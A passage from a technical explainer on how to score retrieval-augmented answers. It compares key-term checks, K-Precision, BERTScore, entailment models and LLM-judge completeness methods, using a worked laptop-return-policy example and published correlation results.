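The percent rule only has to be written once, and it is safe for every question as long as it runs before the step that deletes punctuation.

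"Two weeks" is harder to match. The quick way is to list it as an alias of "14 days", but then every deadline in the test needs its own aliases, and somebody has to revise them whenever the policy changes. If the shop cut its deadline to ten days and the evaluator updated the term but not the alias, the check would accept "two weeks" as correct. A general rule that converts number words to digits and weeks to days would still work after the change, but it takes more work to write and test. It also needs exceptions, since a month has no fixed number of days and two working weeks are usually ten working days.

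Even with both mappings, Answer A only ties with B, because A expresses the fee as "we keep 15% of the price". Mapping "we keep" to "restocking fee" would create false matches with phrases such as "we keep your address on file". It is better to drop "restocking fee" from the list, since the 15 percent already stands for the fee. With only the two figures left, A scores above B. An evaluator who passes only answers with both figures would accept A and D and reject B and C, which is the right result when answers must be both correct and complete.

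B, which gives a false deadline, still gets the same score as C, which leaves out the fee. The false deadline could make a customer miss a refund, so it is worth recording whether a missing figure was left out or replaced by another.

### One wrong number

A term check is most useful when a single error makes an otherwise good answer wrong. In *From Issues to Insights*, Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system that uses developers' discussions of bugs and features to explain the behaviour of Mattermost, a messaging platform. They considered evaluating it with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and embedding scores, but decided that these metrics often penalised valid paraphrases and missed small factual errors, such as confusing "50MB" with "500MB" in a file limit.

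They give no figures for this failure, but it is easy to reproduce. If the reference is "The maximum size for an uploaded file is 50MB" and the answer is the same sentence with "500MB", six of the seven normalised tokens match, so F1 is 0.86. A check for the term "50MB" gives 0. F1 gets closer to 1 as the sentence gets longer, while the term score stays at 0.

Pöttgen and colleagues switched to an LLM judge and did not try an exact check on numbers. They tested the judge by pairing each question with the reference answer to a different one, and the average scores for five models fell to between 0.03 and 0.23. This is reassuring, but rejecting an answer about a different subject is much easier than noticing an extra zero in a number.

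A term check has blind spots too, because it ignores how the terms relate to each other and to the rest of the sentence. Each of these responses contains all three of the shop's terms:

| Response | Fault | Terms found |
|---|---|---|
| "Opened laptops cannot be returned within 14 days, even for a 15 percent restocking fee." | Denies the policy | 3/3 |
| "Unopened laptops can be returned within 14 days for a 15 percent restocking fee." | Attaches the terms to the wrong product | 3/3 |
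| "14 days, 30 days, 15 percent, 20 percent, restocking fee, no fee." | Lists terms without answering | 3/3 |

Denials are probably uncommon in practice. Adlakha and colleagues, whose token recall metric has the same weakness, point out that question-answering models tend to make affirmative statements. Bare lists are also unlikely unless a developer tunes a system to raise its term score. Mixing up subjects is a more common mistake. In *RAG Playground*, Papadimitriou, Gialampoukidis and colleagues (2024) tested two language models with several search methods and measured their accuracy on numbers separately. In every set-up, the models still confused related numbers in the same passages and made errors in converting units and rounding.

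One remedy is a list of forbidden terms. Putting "30 days" on it would catch Answer B and the bare list, but it would also reject a helpful reply such as "You have 14 days, not the 30 days that apply to unopened laptops." A looser version flags every number in the answer that isn't in the reference for a person to review.

Without a reference answer, a program can check the answer's numbers against the retrieved passages. This would catch invented numbers, such as "500MB" when the passages mention only "50MB". It would miss the mistake in Answer B because "30 days" does appear in the passage, though the answer uses it in the wrong place.

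### Two published versions

Developers use phrases such as "keyword recall" and "key terms" for different calculations. The "key terms precision" metric from Papadimitriou and colleagues takes the important words in the retrieved text, excluding stop words (very common ones such as "the" and "of"), and measures their presence in the answer "relative to the ground truth". The passing score is 0.7.

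On one reading of the definition, the program finds the words that occur in both the passage and the reference, then computes the share of them that appear in the answer. This makes the metric a form of recall, despite its name. For the laptop question, there are nine such words: "opened", "laptops", "returned", "14", "days", "15", "percent", "restocking" and "fee". Answer A scores 0.11, B 0.89, C 0.56 and D 1.00. Only B and D pass, so the false answer passes and the correct paraphrase fails.

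These scores are close to the token recall scores (0.08, 0.92, 0.62 and 1.00), because removing a few common words still leaves "laptops" counting as much as "14". Papadimitriou and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between the two metrics across their 319 questions, so reporting both adds little to reporting one. They did not compare either metric with human grades.

*LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find facts in very long texts. People marked the keywords in most of the benchmark's reference answers. The paper illustrates the need for keywords with the reference "Attention is all you need". The answer "CNN is all you need" names the wrong thing but shares four of five words, so its word-overlap F1 is 0.80, while "Attention matters" has the keyword but scores only 0.29.

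Their metric gives an answer zero if it contains less than a set share of the keywords (0.4 for English, 0.2 for Chinese). Otherwise, the answer gets its F1 score, which excludes a list of uninformative words. The threshold gives "CNN is all you need" a zero, but it is less helpful when the reference has several keywords. With the shop's three terms as keywords, Answer B contains two thirds of them, passes the threshold and gets an F1 of about 0.9. Answer C, which is true, contains one third and gets zero.

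Yuan and colleagues tested the metric by giving ChatGLM3-6B-32k, a small model that can read 32,000 tokens at once, texts about eight times that long. If the relevant fact can be anywhere in the text, it falls within the part the model can read about one time in eight, so the model's score shouldn't be much above 12.5 percent. On one Chinese data set, the model scored 26.4 with ordinary F1, 15.5 with the keyword gate added, and 8.4 with uninformative words also removed.

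This is good evidence that ordinary F1 gave credit for irrelevant matches. It doesn't show that the new score is accurate, because a metric that wrongly rejected good answers would also produce scores below the ceiling. On texts short enough for the model to read in full, the same changes lowered its score from 66.5 to 51.2, and a ceiling of 100 doesn't show how much of that drop was justified.

### K-Precision

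The K in K-Precision stands for knowledge, meaning the passages given to the model. If an answer has $n$ tokens and $s$ of them appear in those passages, then

$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{s}{n}$$

The score is unaffected by how much of the passages the answer leaves out. Adlakha and colleagues chose this form because a faithful answer can be a small part of a long passage, and an F1 between the answer and the passage (K-F1) would be lower just because the answer is short.

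| Text | Tokens | Found in passage | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 13 | 11 | 0.85 |
| A (correct paraphrase) | 14 | 2 | 0.14 |
| B (wrong deadline) | 13 | 11 | 0.85 |
| C (no fee) | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| D (unsupported addition) | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |

The reference falls short of 1 only because the passage doesn't contain the words "can" and "for". Answer C omits the fee, but the passage supports everything it says, so its high score is right for a faithfulness metric. D loses points for its unsupported sentence, as it should. But A, which is fully faithful, scores far below D because it uses the shop assistant's words instead of the document's. B ties with the reference because "30" appears in the sentence about unopened laptops, and K-Precision doesn't depend on which sentence a word comes from.

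Retrieving more text can also raise the score. Suppose the search had returned one more passage, "Repairs usually take three working days." The passage has nothing to do with refunds, but it contains "usually", "three" and "working", so D's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.75.

Something similar may have happened in the experiments by Adlakha and colleagues. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 had a K-Precision of 65.5 percent when it received only the passage known to contain the answer. With eight retrieved passages, its K-Precision was 81.5 percent, even though the eight didn't include that passage for 63 percent of the questions. The answers also changed, so the extra words available to match may not fully explain the increase. Still, K-Precision is unsafe for comparing two systems that retrieve different amounts of text.

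### How K-Precision compared with human grades in 2023

Adlakha and colleagues tested K-Precision on answers from the same four models they used for correctness. They gave each model a passage that was supposed to contain the answer and had two people mark each response as fully, partially or not at all supported by the passage. They dropped cases where the passage turned out to be irrelevant, which left 544 of 600 responses. The two graders agreed 86.3 percent of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 70.6 percent, and a third person settled disagreements.

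The researchers then counted only full support as faithful and correlated each metric with the result. The figures are Spearman's correlations times 100.

| Metric | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 55 |
| K-Precision | 50 |
| Q², which generates and answers questions about the response | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 24 |
| BERTScore precision against the passage | 23 |
| FaithCritic, a model trained to detect hallucinations | 11 |
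| K-F1 | −10 |

In 2023, then, counting words measured faithfulness nearly as well as the best available LLM judge, and much better than a cheaper one. Both judges are now several generations old, so the table doesn't show how K-Precision compares with current ones. The test was also small. People found 85.3 percent of the responses fully supported, so the correlations depend on only about 80 unfaithful ones, and the five-point difference between the top two metrics doesn't mean much.

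K-F1 has a negative correlation, probably because it rewards length. A longer answer covers more of the passage but is also more likely to include something unsupported.

Word counting is weakest on the partially supported responses, which tended to follow the passage's wording but slightly change some of the facts. In one case, the passage gave the average cruising speed of a dragonfly as about 9.9 miles per hour, and GPT-3.5 changed it to "about 10-15 miles per hour" in an answer that otherwise stayed close to the text. As with the 50MB problem, the error has little effect on K-Precision or F1 because most of the other words match.

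K-Precision needs a special rule for refusals. Adlakha and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer, and treated that phrase as an extra passage so that an honest refusal wouldn't score badly. A model that always refused would then have had perfect K-Precision, so they also measured how often models refused when they had the right passage. Llama-2 often explained its refusals in words that weren't in the passages. This lowered its K-Precision by 7 to 14 points on the three data sets, even though explaining a refusal is hardly unfaithful.

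A system that copies the whole passage, by contrast, gets a K-Precision of 1.00. So does one that copies only the sentence about unopened laptops, which is faithful to the passage but useless to this customer.

Partial copying can distort comparisons between real systems. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) compares an ordinary RAG system with versions that first highlight relevant text and then summarise it. On one data set, the ordinary system had a K-Precision of 0.76 and the others had 0.63 to 0.70. LLM judges' assessments differed notably from these scores, and the paper concludes that K-Precision inflates the scores of systems that reproduce the source word for word.

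Later evaluators have kept the idea but changed the matching. Katsis and colleagues use a version based on the embedding metric BERTScore and take its harmonic mean with a similar measure of recall and ROUGE-L. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, keeps this combined score. Matching by meaning should help paraphrases such as Answer A, but in the 2023 data it correlated less than half as well with human grades as plain K-Precision did. Those results come from older models and short factual questions and may not carry over to long conversations, but they do mean that the newer form needs its own evidence.

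### Names, statutes and part numbers

Neither of the keyword metrics above comes with a test against human grades, so the evidence for matching key terms is mostly indirect. The best of it comes from a question collection by Libovický and colleagues, in which most reference answers are short noun phrases, such as the name of a singer or a cave. The models answered without retrieval, and two native speakers graded each model's answers.

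The researchers compared the human grades with several metrics, including chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of whole words. This suits Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, where the endings of names change with their role in the sentence. For ranking models on text questions, chrF had an average Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the human grades, compared with 0.95 for an LLM judge. For individual answers, the correlations were 0.59 for chrF, 0.48 for ROUGE-L and 0.79 for the judge. Libovický and colleagues attribute the overlap metrics' good results to the many names in the answers, where an exact match is more informative than in a translation or summary.

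*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) supports the same explanation. It found that ROUGE agreed with human grades of the factual accuracy of story summaries better than BERTScore did, and attributes this to ROUGE's ability to detect repeated characters and places.

The advantage disappears when a good answer has no fixed set of terms. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), exact match, a simple accuracy score and ROUGE-L correlated reasonably well with human grades on closed questions but failed on open-ended ones, because the reference answers were incomplete. Terms taken from an incomplete reference would have the same gaps.

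Results for overlap metrics in law are mixed. *KoBLEX* (2025) is a set of legal questions that require multi-step reasoning from statutory provisions. On it, token F1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with human scores, well above ROUGE-L (0.32) and an earlier faithfulness score (0.07), while an LLM judge with detailed legal guidelines reached 0.85. *All for law and law for all* (2025), which presents another legal RAG system, abandoned ROUGE recall because the metric penalised correct answers that used different words. The paper also observes that a model given more retrieved passages may write shorter, more focused answers, which lowers recall even if the answers are better.

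These results are easier to reconcile if an evaluator scores the explanation and the citations in a legal answer separately. An explanation can be worded in many ways, so counting matching words will penalise good paraphrases. Citations need an exact match, because citing section 21 instead of section 12 is an error. The evaluator can check them against a short list of required citations and use another metric for the reasoning.

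The same division applies to part numbers and drug names, where tolerating small differences is dangerous. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Their names share the first four and last four letters, so chrF would give partial credit for the wrong drug, while a whole-word check would give none. The whole-word check would also reject a correct brand name unless someone had added it to the list of accepted terms.

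## Similarity of meaning computed by a fixed model

Word matching needs a hand-written rule to connect Answer A's "two weeks" with the reference's "14 days". Semantic similarity metrics are meant to work without such rules, by comparing the texts' embeddings (vectors). Two related kinds of metric use networks with more specific training. Equivalence classifiers estimate whether an answer could replace the reference, and entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another. All three kinds are programmatic.

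### One vector for a whole text

The simplest method gives the answer one vector, $u$, and the reference another, $v$, often by averaging the vectors of their tokens. It then computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

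These networks learn from the contexts in which words occur. "Two weeks" and "14 days" occur in similar sentences about deadlines, so they should get similar vectors, which brings Answer A closer to the reference. But "30 days" occurs in such sentences too, and Answer B copies the rest of the reference word for word, so B will probably still be closer to the reference than A.

Newer embedding models still have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For a question about who owns over 15 percent of a company, the vector for "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" should be closer to the question's vector than the vector for the same sentence with 5 percent. On average, the correct answer was closer 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.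 Models built from large language models did better than older types (56 percent against 51), and one of them, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74 percent on numbers such as 0.8. For two-digit whole numbers, like the shop's deadlines, the average was 52.5 percent. This is only indirect evidence about scoring answers, because the task requires recognizing that 20 is more than 15, which comparing an answer with a reference doesn't.

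### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) compares texts token by token instead. A language model such as BERT gives every token a contextual vector, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. The program computes the cosine between the vectors of every token in the reference and every token in the answer. It then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. Several tokens can share a match under this method, which is called greedy matching.

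If the reference has token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the answer has $y_1, \dots, y_n$, then

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore computes token recall, precision and F1 with partial credit for similar words. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference, even though the second is closer in meaning.

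In the laptop example, "weeks" in Answer A can now get credit for its similarity to "days". But 12 of the reference's 13 tokens also appear in Answer B, in an almost identical sentence, so their similarities should be close to 1. Even if "14" had zero similarity to every token in B, B's recall would be about 12/13, or 0.92. In practice "14" will match "30" or "15" fairly well, which raises the score. Answer A could score higher than B only if its loose matches were nearly as strong as B's exact ones.

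An optional weighting, similar to tf-idf, gives more influence to tokens that are rare in the reference answers, so it has the same weakness with common numbers.

Raw BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow, high range. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version that replaces each score $s$ with $(s-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score for randomly paired sentences. If $b$ were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change how the answers rank.

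In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for story generation, BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08 on a ten-point scale across 32 system configurations, while LLM judges' scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The two still ranked the configurations similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70. Small differences in BERTScore can therefore be informative, but a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that an answer is 85 percent correct.

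### Agreement with people and with judges

BERTScore did well in its original setting, machine translation. When Zhang and colleagues compared whole translation systems, BERTScore's F1 had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.988 with human grades for six of the seven languages translated into English. For the seventh, Turkish, the correlation was 0.499, below BLEU's 0.657.

Question answering is harder for BERTScore because answers are often much longer than their references. In the 2023 data from Adlakha and colleagues, BERTScore F1 had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with human grades of correctness, compared with 0.60 for plain token recall. Wordy answers explain part of the gap, since BERTScore's recall alone reached 0.39 and its precision only 0.21. Partial credit for wrong answers may explain some of the rest, since word matching gives no credit for naming the wrong city, but the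 vectors for the two cities may be similar.

Janiak and colleagues found the same order in 2025, using labels from an LLM judge. BERTScore's AUROC was 0.769 on Llama's answers and 0.730 on Mistral's, both about 0.1 below ROUGE's.

For longer answers, the kind of question seems to affect a metric's agreement with human grades more than whether the metric compares words or vectors. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people grade 2,079 answers from seven language models for correctness and informativeness. The table shows each metric's overall Spearman correlation with those grades.

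| Questions | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, from Wikipedia pages | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Factual but ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Open-ended, from Yahoo! Answers | −0.24 | −0.08 |

On the open-ended questions, BERTScore's correlations for individual models ranged from −0.10 to 0.26, so it was of little use there even for comparing answers by the same model.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports a larger gap in favour of word overlap. On 45 solutions that people graded without knowing who or what had written them, sentence-embedding similarity correlated at 0.32 with the grades, compared with 0.70 for BLEU and 0.72 for METEOR. MoverScore, which also uses embeddings, correlated more strongly than sentence-embedding similarity. The sample is small, but the results give no sign that embeddings solve the problem in a field where exact terms matter.

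### Four models in four different orders

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares four models on 11,515 Reddit questions from September 2025. The reference for each question is a language model's summary of people's replies. The entailment column gives the share of answers that an entailment model classified as following from the summary. All figures are percentages.

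| Model | BLEU-1 (single words) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 | Cosine | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.57 | 6.89 | 83.29 | 99.20 | 9.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.71 | 9.72 | 83.33 | 99.10 | 3.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.58 | 11.54 | 84.03 | 99.47 | 4.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.17 | 13.16 | 84.83 | 99.51 | 8.71 |

Llama ranks first by BLEU-1, Mistral by ROUGE-L, BERTScore and cosine similarity, and Gemma2 by entailment, although Gemma2 ranks last by BLEU-1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Gemma2's high BERTScore precision (85.55) and low recall (81.18) suggest that its answers covered less of the summary. This may explain why it ranks first by entailment, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer that could fail to follow from the reference. Without human grades, the table can't show which ranking is right.

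Krishnappa and colleagues' own examples cast doubt on their interpretation that the high cosines show the models preserved the summaries' meaning in different words. For a question about the strangest unsolved mystery, the summary mentioned the pyramids, Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. One model answered with Amelia Earhart's disappearance, which the summary didn't mention, and its answer had a cosine of 99.52 percent. The answer is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the same thing as the summary. Another model answered a question about common words at work with a bare list that began "Hello, thanks, please", which had a cosine of 97.95 percent with a prose summary. With this network, a cosine of 98 or 99 percent seems to indicate little more than that both texts are in English and on related subjects. Scoring randomly paired answers and summaries, as Zhang and colleagues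 did for their baseline, would test this.

### Classifiers trained to recognise equivalent answers

A network can also learn from human judgments of whether answers are equivalent. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected more than 23,000 such judgments in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. They count an answer as equivalent if it contains at least the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. The definition is deliberately one-sided, so an answer may improve on the reference but not omit relevant information from it. By this standard, A should pass, and B and C should fail.

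BEM, short for BERT matching, is a BERT model trained on part of this data. Its input includes the question as well as the two answers, because equivalence can depend on the question. For example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only if the question is about teachers. On test pairs from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, BEM agreed with people 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 percent for BERTScore and 76.0 percent for token F1.

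BEM was trained on short answers copied from passages, and its advantage shrinks on other material. In Adlakha and colleagues' data, its correlation with human grades was 0.54, well above BERTScore's but below token recall's. Bulian and colleagues also warn that BEM tends to accept answers with added details, such as a middle name or a more exact date, even if the source doesn't support those details. It might therefore accept Answer D's sentence about refunds.

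More varied training data seems to help. For *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter model on about a million examples, using answers from 36 language models. On four sets of questions about given passages, its accuracy was 88 to 91 percent, including 88 percent on the two sets absent from its training data. ROUGE-L, applied to the final answer extracted from each response, was 67 to 77 percent accurate, and two LLM judges with 12 and 14 billion parameters ranged from 81 to 93 percent.

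One language model, Nemotron, supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the classifier also gets credit for reproducing Nemotron's mistakes. But people agreed with Nemotron's labels 97.5 percent of the time on a sample of 3,212 annotations, which limits the problem. A small, fixed model that has learned to compare answers can therefore do much better than general-purpose embeddings, which have learned only which texts are alike.

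### Entailment

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Unlike cosine similarity, entailment depends on the order of the texts. Answer D entails Answer C, but C doesn't entail D, because C contains nothing about a fee or refunds.

The order also determines which quality the score measures. To check correctness and completeness, an evaluator asks whether the answer entails the reference. To check faithfulness, the evaluator asks whether the passage entails the answer. An ideal model would give these verdicts:

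| Answer | Answer entails reference? | Passage entails answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | Yes, if the question shows what "it" is | Yes |
| B (wrong deadline) | No, if "within 14 days" sets a limit | No |
| C (no fee) | No | Yes |
| D (unsupported addition) | Yes | No |

The condition for Answer B is needed because, read literally, a policy that allows returns within 30 days also allows them within 14, so a model could reasonably label B as entailing the reference. The passage check doesn't have this problem, because permission to return a laptop within 14 days doesn't imply permission to return it on day 20.

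Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested the first kind of check on 3,000 answers from five language models. They put the question before both the answer and the reference, then used the probability of entailment as the score. Three people graded each answer, and the score agreed with the majority on 83.6 percent of answers, the same as a GPT-4o judge and slightly more than BEM (82.3 percent). Also checking whether the reference appears word for word in the answer raised agreement to 84.5 percent.

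The published figures imply that people accepted about 73 percent of the answers, so a program that accepted every answer would have agreed with them 73 percent of the time. The entailment model beat that baseline by a useful but modest margin. Balamurali and Cheng say that their method misses subtleties such as partly correct answers. GPT-4o is an old model, and they restricted it to a one-digit verdict, so the tie is weak evidence about current judges.

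Checking an answer against source passages appears to be harder. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested several detectors of unsupported answers on HaluEval, a benchmark with answers from ChatGPT. With thresholds set to catch about 95 percent of the unsupported answers, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large also flagged every supported answer, and a combination of two entailment models flagged 57 percent of them. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, wrongly flagged 7 percent of the supported answers but caught 67 percent of the unsupported ones. When Sinha relaxed the threshold for a combined embedding and entailment score until it also caught about 67 percent, it still wrongly flagged about 78 percent of the supported answers.

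### Thresholds and practical uses

Sinha's combined score also shows that a threshold may not carry over to new data. Higher scores mean an answer is more likely to be unsupported. On Natural Questions, where Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, a threshold of 0.474 caught about 95 percent of them with no false alarms. On HaluEval, catching the same share required a threshold of 0.060.

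Neither threshold would work on the other data set. Unsupported answers in HaluEval averaged 0.332, so a threshold of 0.474 would miss most of them. Supported answers in Natural Questions averaged 0.110, so a threshold of 0.060 would flag most of them. The swapped answers were easy to separate because they were about something else, whereas ChatGPT's errors stayed close to the source. An evaluator who tests a similarity metric only on mismatched answers will greatly overestimate how well it works.

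The same experiment supports using similarity to spot off-topic answers. If a customer asks about laptops and the system replies with the shop's opening hours, the developer can spot the error from the answer's low similarity to the reference or passage, which takes little compute to measure.

Similarity can also group near-duplicate answers so that a person doesn't have to read hundreds of versions of the same reply. A developer can monitor a system by asking it the same test questions every day and comparing its answers with the previous day's. A sudden drop in average similarity is a reason to look at what changed. However, if the system switched from "14 days" to "30 days" in every answer, the average might hardly move, and a grouping program might put both versions together. Comparing the numbers in the answers as well would catch this change.

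## Completeness as judged by a language model

An LLM judge can look for facts missing from an answer, whereas a fixed similarity model can show only how close two texts are. The judge's verdict depends on the standard of completeness that the prompt sets.

### Three standards, and a case in which they disagree

Some evaluators measure completeness against the question, as in AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance*. The judge in *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (2024) checks whether the answer provides all the information the user's question calls for. Other evaluators count this as part of relevance. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), which tests a RAG system for a Danish encyclopedia, the judge's instructions for scoring relevance include checking whether the answer addresses all key parts of the question.

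Another standard is the content of the retrieved passages. In *GroUSE* (2024), a test of LLM judges, the judge grades from 1 to 5 how much of the relevant information in the passages the answer covers. If the passages contain nothing that answers the question, the judge gives no grade. The third common standard is a reference answer or a list of nuggets.

The standard can differ even within one company's documentation. One page from Galileo, which sells evaluation tools, defines completeness as coverage of the relevant information in the retrieved passages. But according to Galileo's *ensuring complete use of retrieved data*, the judge compares the response with its own knowledge of the topic. Such a judge could detect that an answer about the Moon landings left out Neil Armstrong, but not that an answer left out a restocking fee mentioned only in a shop's documents.

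A variation on the laptop example shows how the three common standards differ. Suppose the shop also requires the charger, so the reference is "Opened laptops can be returned within 14 days with their charger for a 15 percent restocking fee." The search finds the deadline and the charger rule but misses the fee, and the system answers, "You can return an opened laptop within 14 days at no charge."

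| Standard | What the answer covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Gives a deadline and a cost | 2/2 |
| Retrieved passages | Gives the deadline, omits the charger | 1/2 |
| Reference | Gives the deadline, omits the charger and the fee | 1/3 |

Token recall approximates the reference standard. Here it is 0.31, close to one third, but the match is partly due to chance. If the answer began "Opened laptops can be returned within 14 days", it would contain the same facts but have a token recall of 0.50.

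Judging completeness against the question needs no preparation, but a false reply can pass. Judging it against the retrieved passages can't detect what the search missed. Judging it against a reference can detect both problems, but only if somebody has written down the right facts.

Results are hard to interpret when a study defines completeness by one standard and tests it by another. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define completeness as whether the output includes all critical information from the input context. They had no human grades of completeness for RAG answers, so they made test cases by deleting sentences from reference answers. The full reference got the top label and the shortened versions got lower ones. On three data sets, the best of ten judges had a Kendall's tau of 0.40 to 0.43 with these labels. A jury of judges, which a program picked anew for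 each answer, reached 0.44 to 0.54.

These figures may understate how good the judges were. A judge that followed the definition could mark a full reference answer as incomplete because the passages contained something more, or accept a shortened one because the deleted sentence wasn't critical. Both verdicts would count as errors against the labels.

### One grade or many checks

The simplest way to use a judge is to ask for one grade. On the GroUSE scale, a 3 means the answer reasonably addresses a number of relevant aspects but has gaps, and a 2 means it covers only a minimal part of the relevant information. Answer C, which gives the laptop deadline but not the fee, could get either grade. A developer also can't tell from the grade which fact is missing.

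People also have trouble assigning such grades. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026), two people graded the overall quality of 24 answers from 1 to 5, and their grades correlated at only 0.61. Each person's grades correlated about the same with the LLM judge's (0.69 and 0.64).

The alternative to a single grade is to split the standard into separate facts or requirements and ask the judge a yes-or-no question about each, which is easier to answer. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that a single grade forces the judge to combine many considerations into one number, which hides its reasoning and makes the result harder to reproduce.

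Judges seem to score more consistently when the criteria are definite. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) had two judges score answers about research papers. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 on how well an answer connected different papers, which the rubric defined by something the judges could count. The correlation was 0.04 on a general impression of how well grounded the answer was, partly because one judge gave almost everything close to 10 out of 10.

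*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that telling the judge what to look for mattered far more than splitting up the verdict. When three Claude models gave a free-form verdict on reports that had missed a finding, they passed 75 to 100 percent of them, because the prompt didn't tell them to check for completeness. Six hand-written checks caught every flaw, whether they were presented as a yes-or-no checklist, a paragraph that the judge read as a whole, or a set of scores from 1 to 5. In all three formats, the checks also passed at least 95.8 percent of the correct reports.

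A checklist can also be too strict. At most 4.2 percent of correct reports passed a model-generated checklist, because a report had to satisfy every check. On a larger set of reports, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6 to 69.4 percent.

Splitting a judgement into parts sometimes lowers a model's agreement with people. In one task in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), GPT-4o's scores had a tau of 0.536 with human grades when it used a single overall rubric and 0.167 when it graded the parts separately. The paper attributes the drop partly to how the part scores were added up, since people may not weight the parts equally.

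*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared claim-by-claim checking with a single overall judgement, using closely matched prompts. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, the overall judgement was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate for all four judges. On another data set, claim-by-claim checking did at least as well. This is only indirect evidence about completeness, because the claim-by-claim method split the system's answer into claims, and a judge has to split the reference to find omissions.

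More detailed criteria can also make judges agree with each other more without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a model to break rubrics into small sub-criteria and clarify the ones that judges interpreted differently. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their verdicts were no closer to people's.

The strongest reason to check completeness one fact at a time is that the result shows which fact is missing. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes a compromise in which the judge reads everything once and returns separate lists of covered and missing facts. This uses the least compute of the paper's three methods, but its results are less detailed and harder to interpret.

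### How AutoNuggetizer builds and marks a list

The best-tested way to check facts one at a time goes back to a TREC competition in 2003. Human assessors listed the nuggets for each question and marked which ones each answer included. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both steps with a program called AutoNuggetizer, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. It works as follows:

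1. **Judge the documents.** Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or an LLM-based program called UMBRELA, grade the passages that systems retrieved for a question. Every passage that is at least related to the question goes on to the next step.
2. **Extract nuggets.** GPT-4o reads these passages in batches and keeps updating a list of facts, each no more than 12 words long. The list can hold up to 30 nuggets, with the most important first.
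3. **Label them.** GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential.
4. **Keep 20.** The program sorts the nuggets by importance and drops any after the twentieth. These are usually okay nuggets, but some vital ones go too if there are more than 20.
5. **Mark the answer.** GPT-4o reads a system's answer and marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

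A nugget is marked "supported" if the answer conveys its meaning, even if the two share no words. This is different from faithfulness, which concerns whether the passages back up the answer.

The main score is strict vital recall, the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. If there are $N_v$ vital nuggets, then

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{i=1}^{N_v} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the answer fully supports vital nugget $i$ and 0 otherwise. A partly supported nugget counts for nothing, and so do all the okay nuggets.

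The laptop question has two vital nuggets, the 14-day limit and the 15 percent fee. An accurate judge would mark the answers like this:

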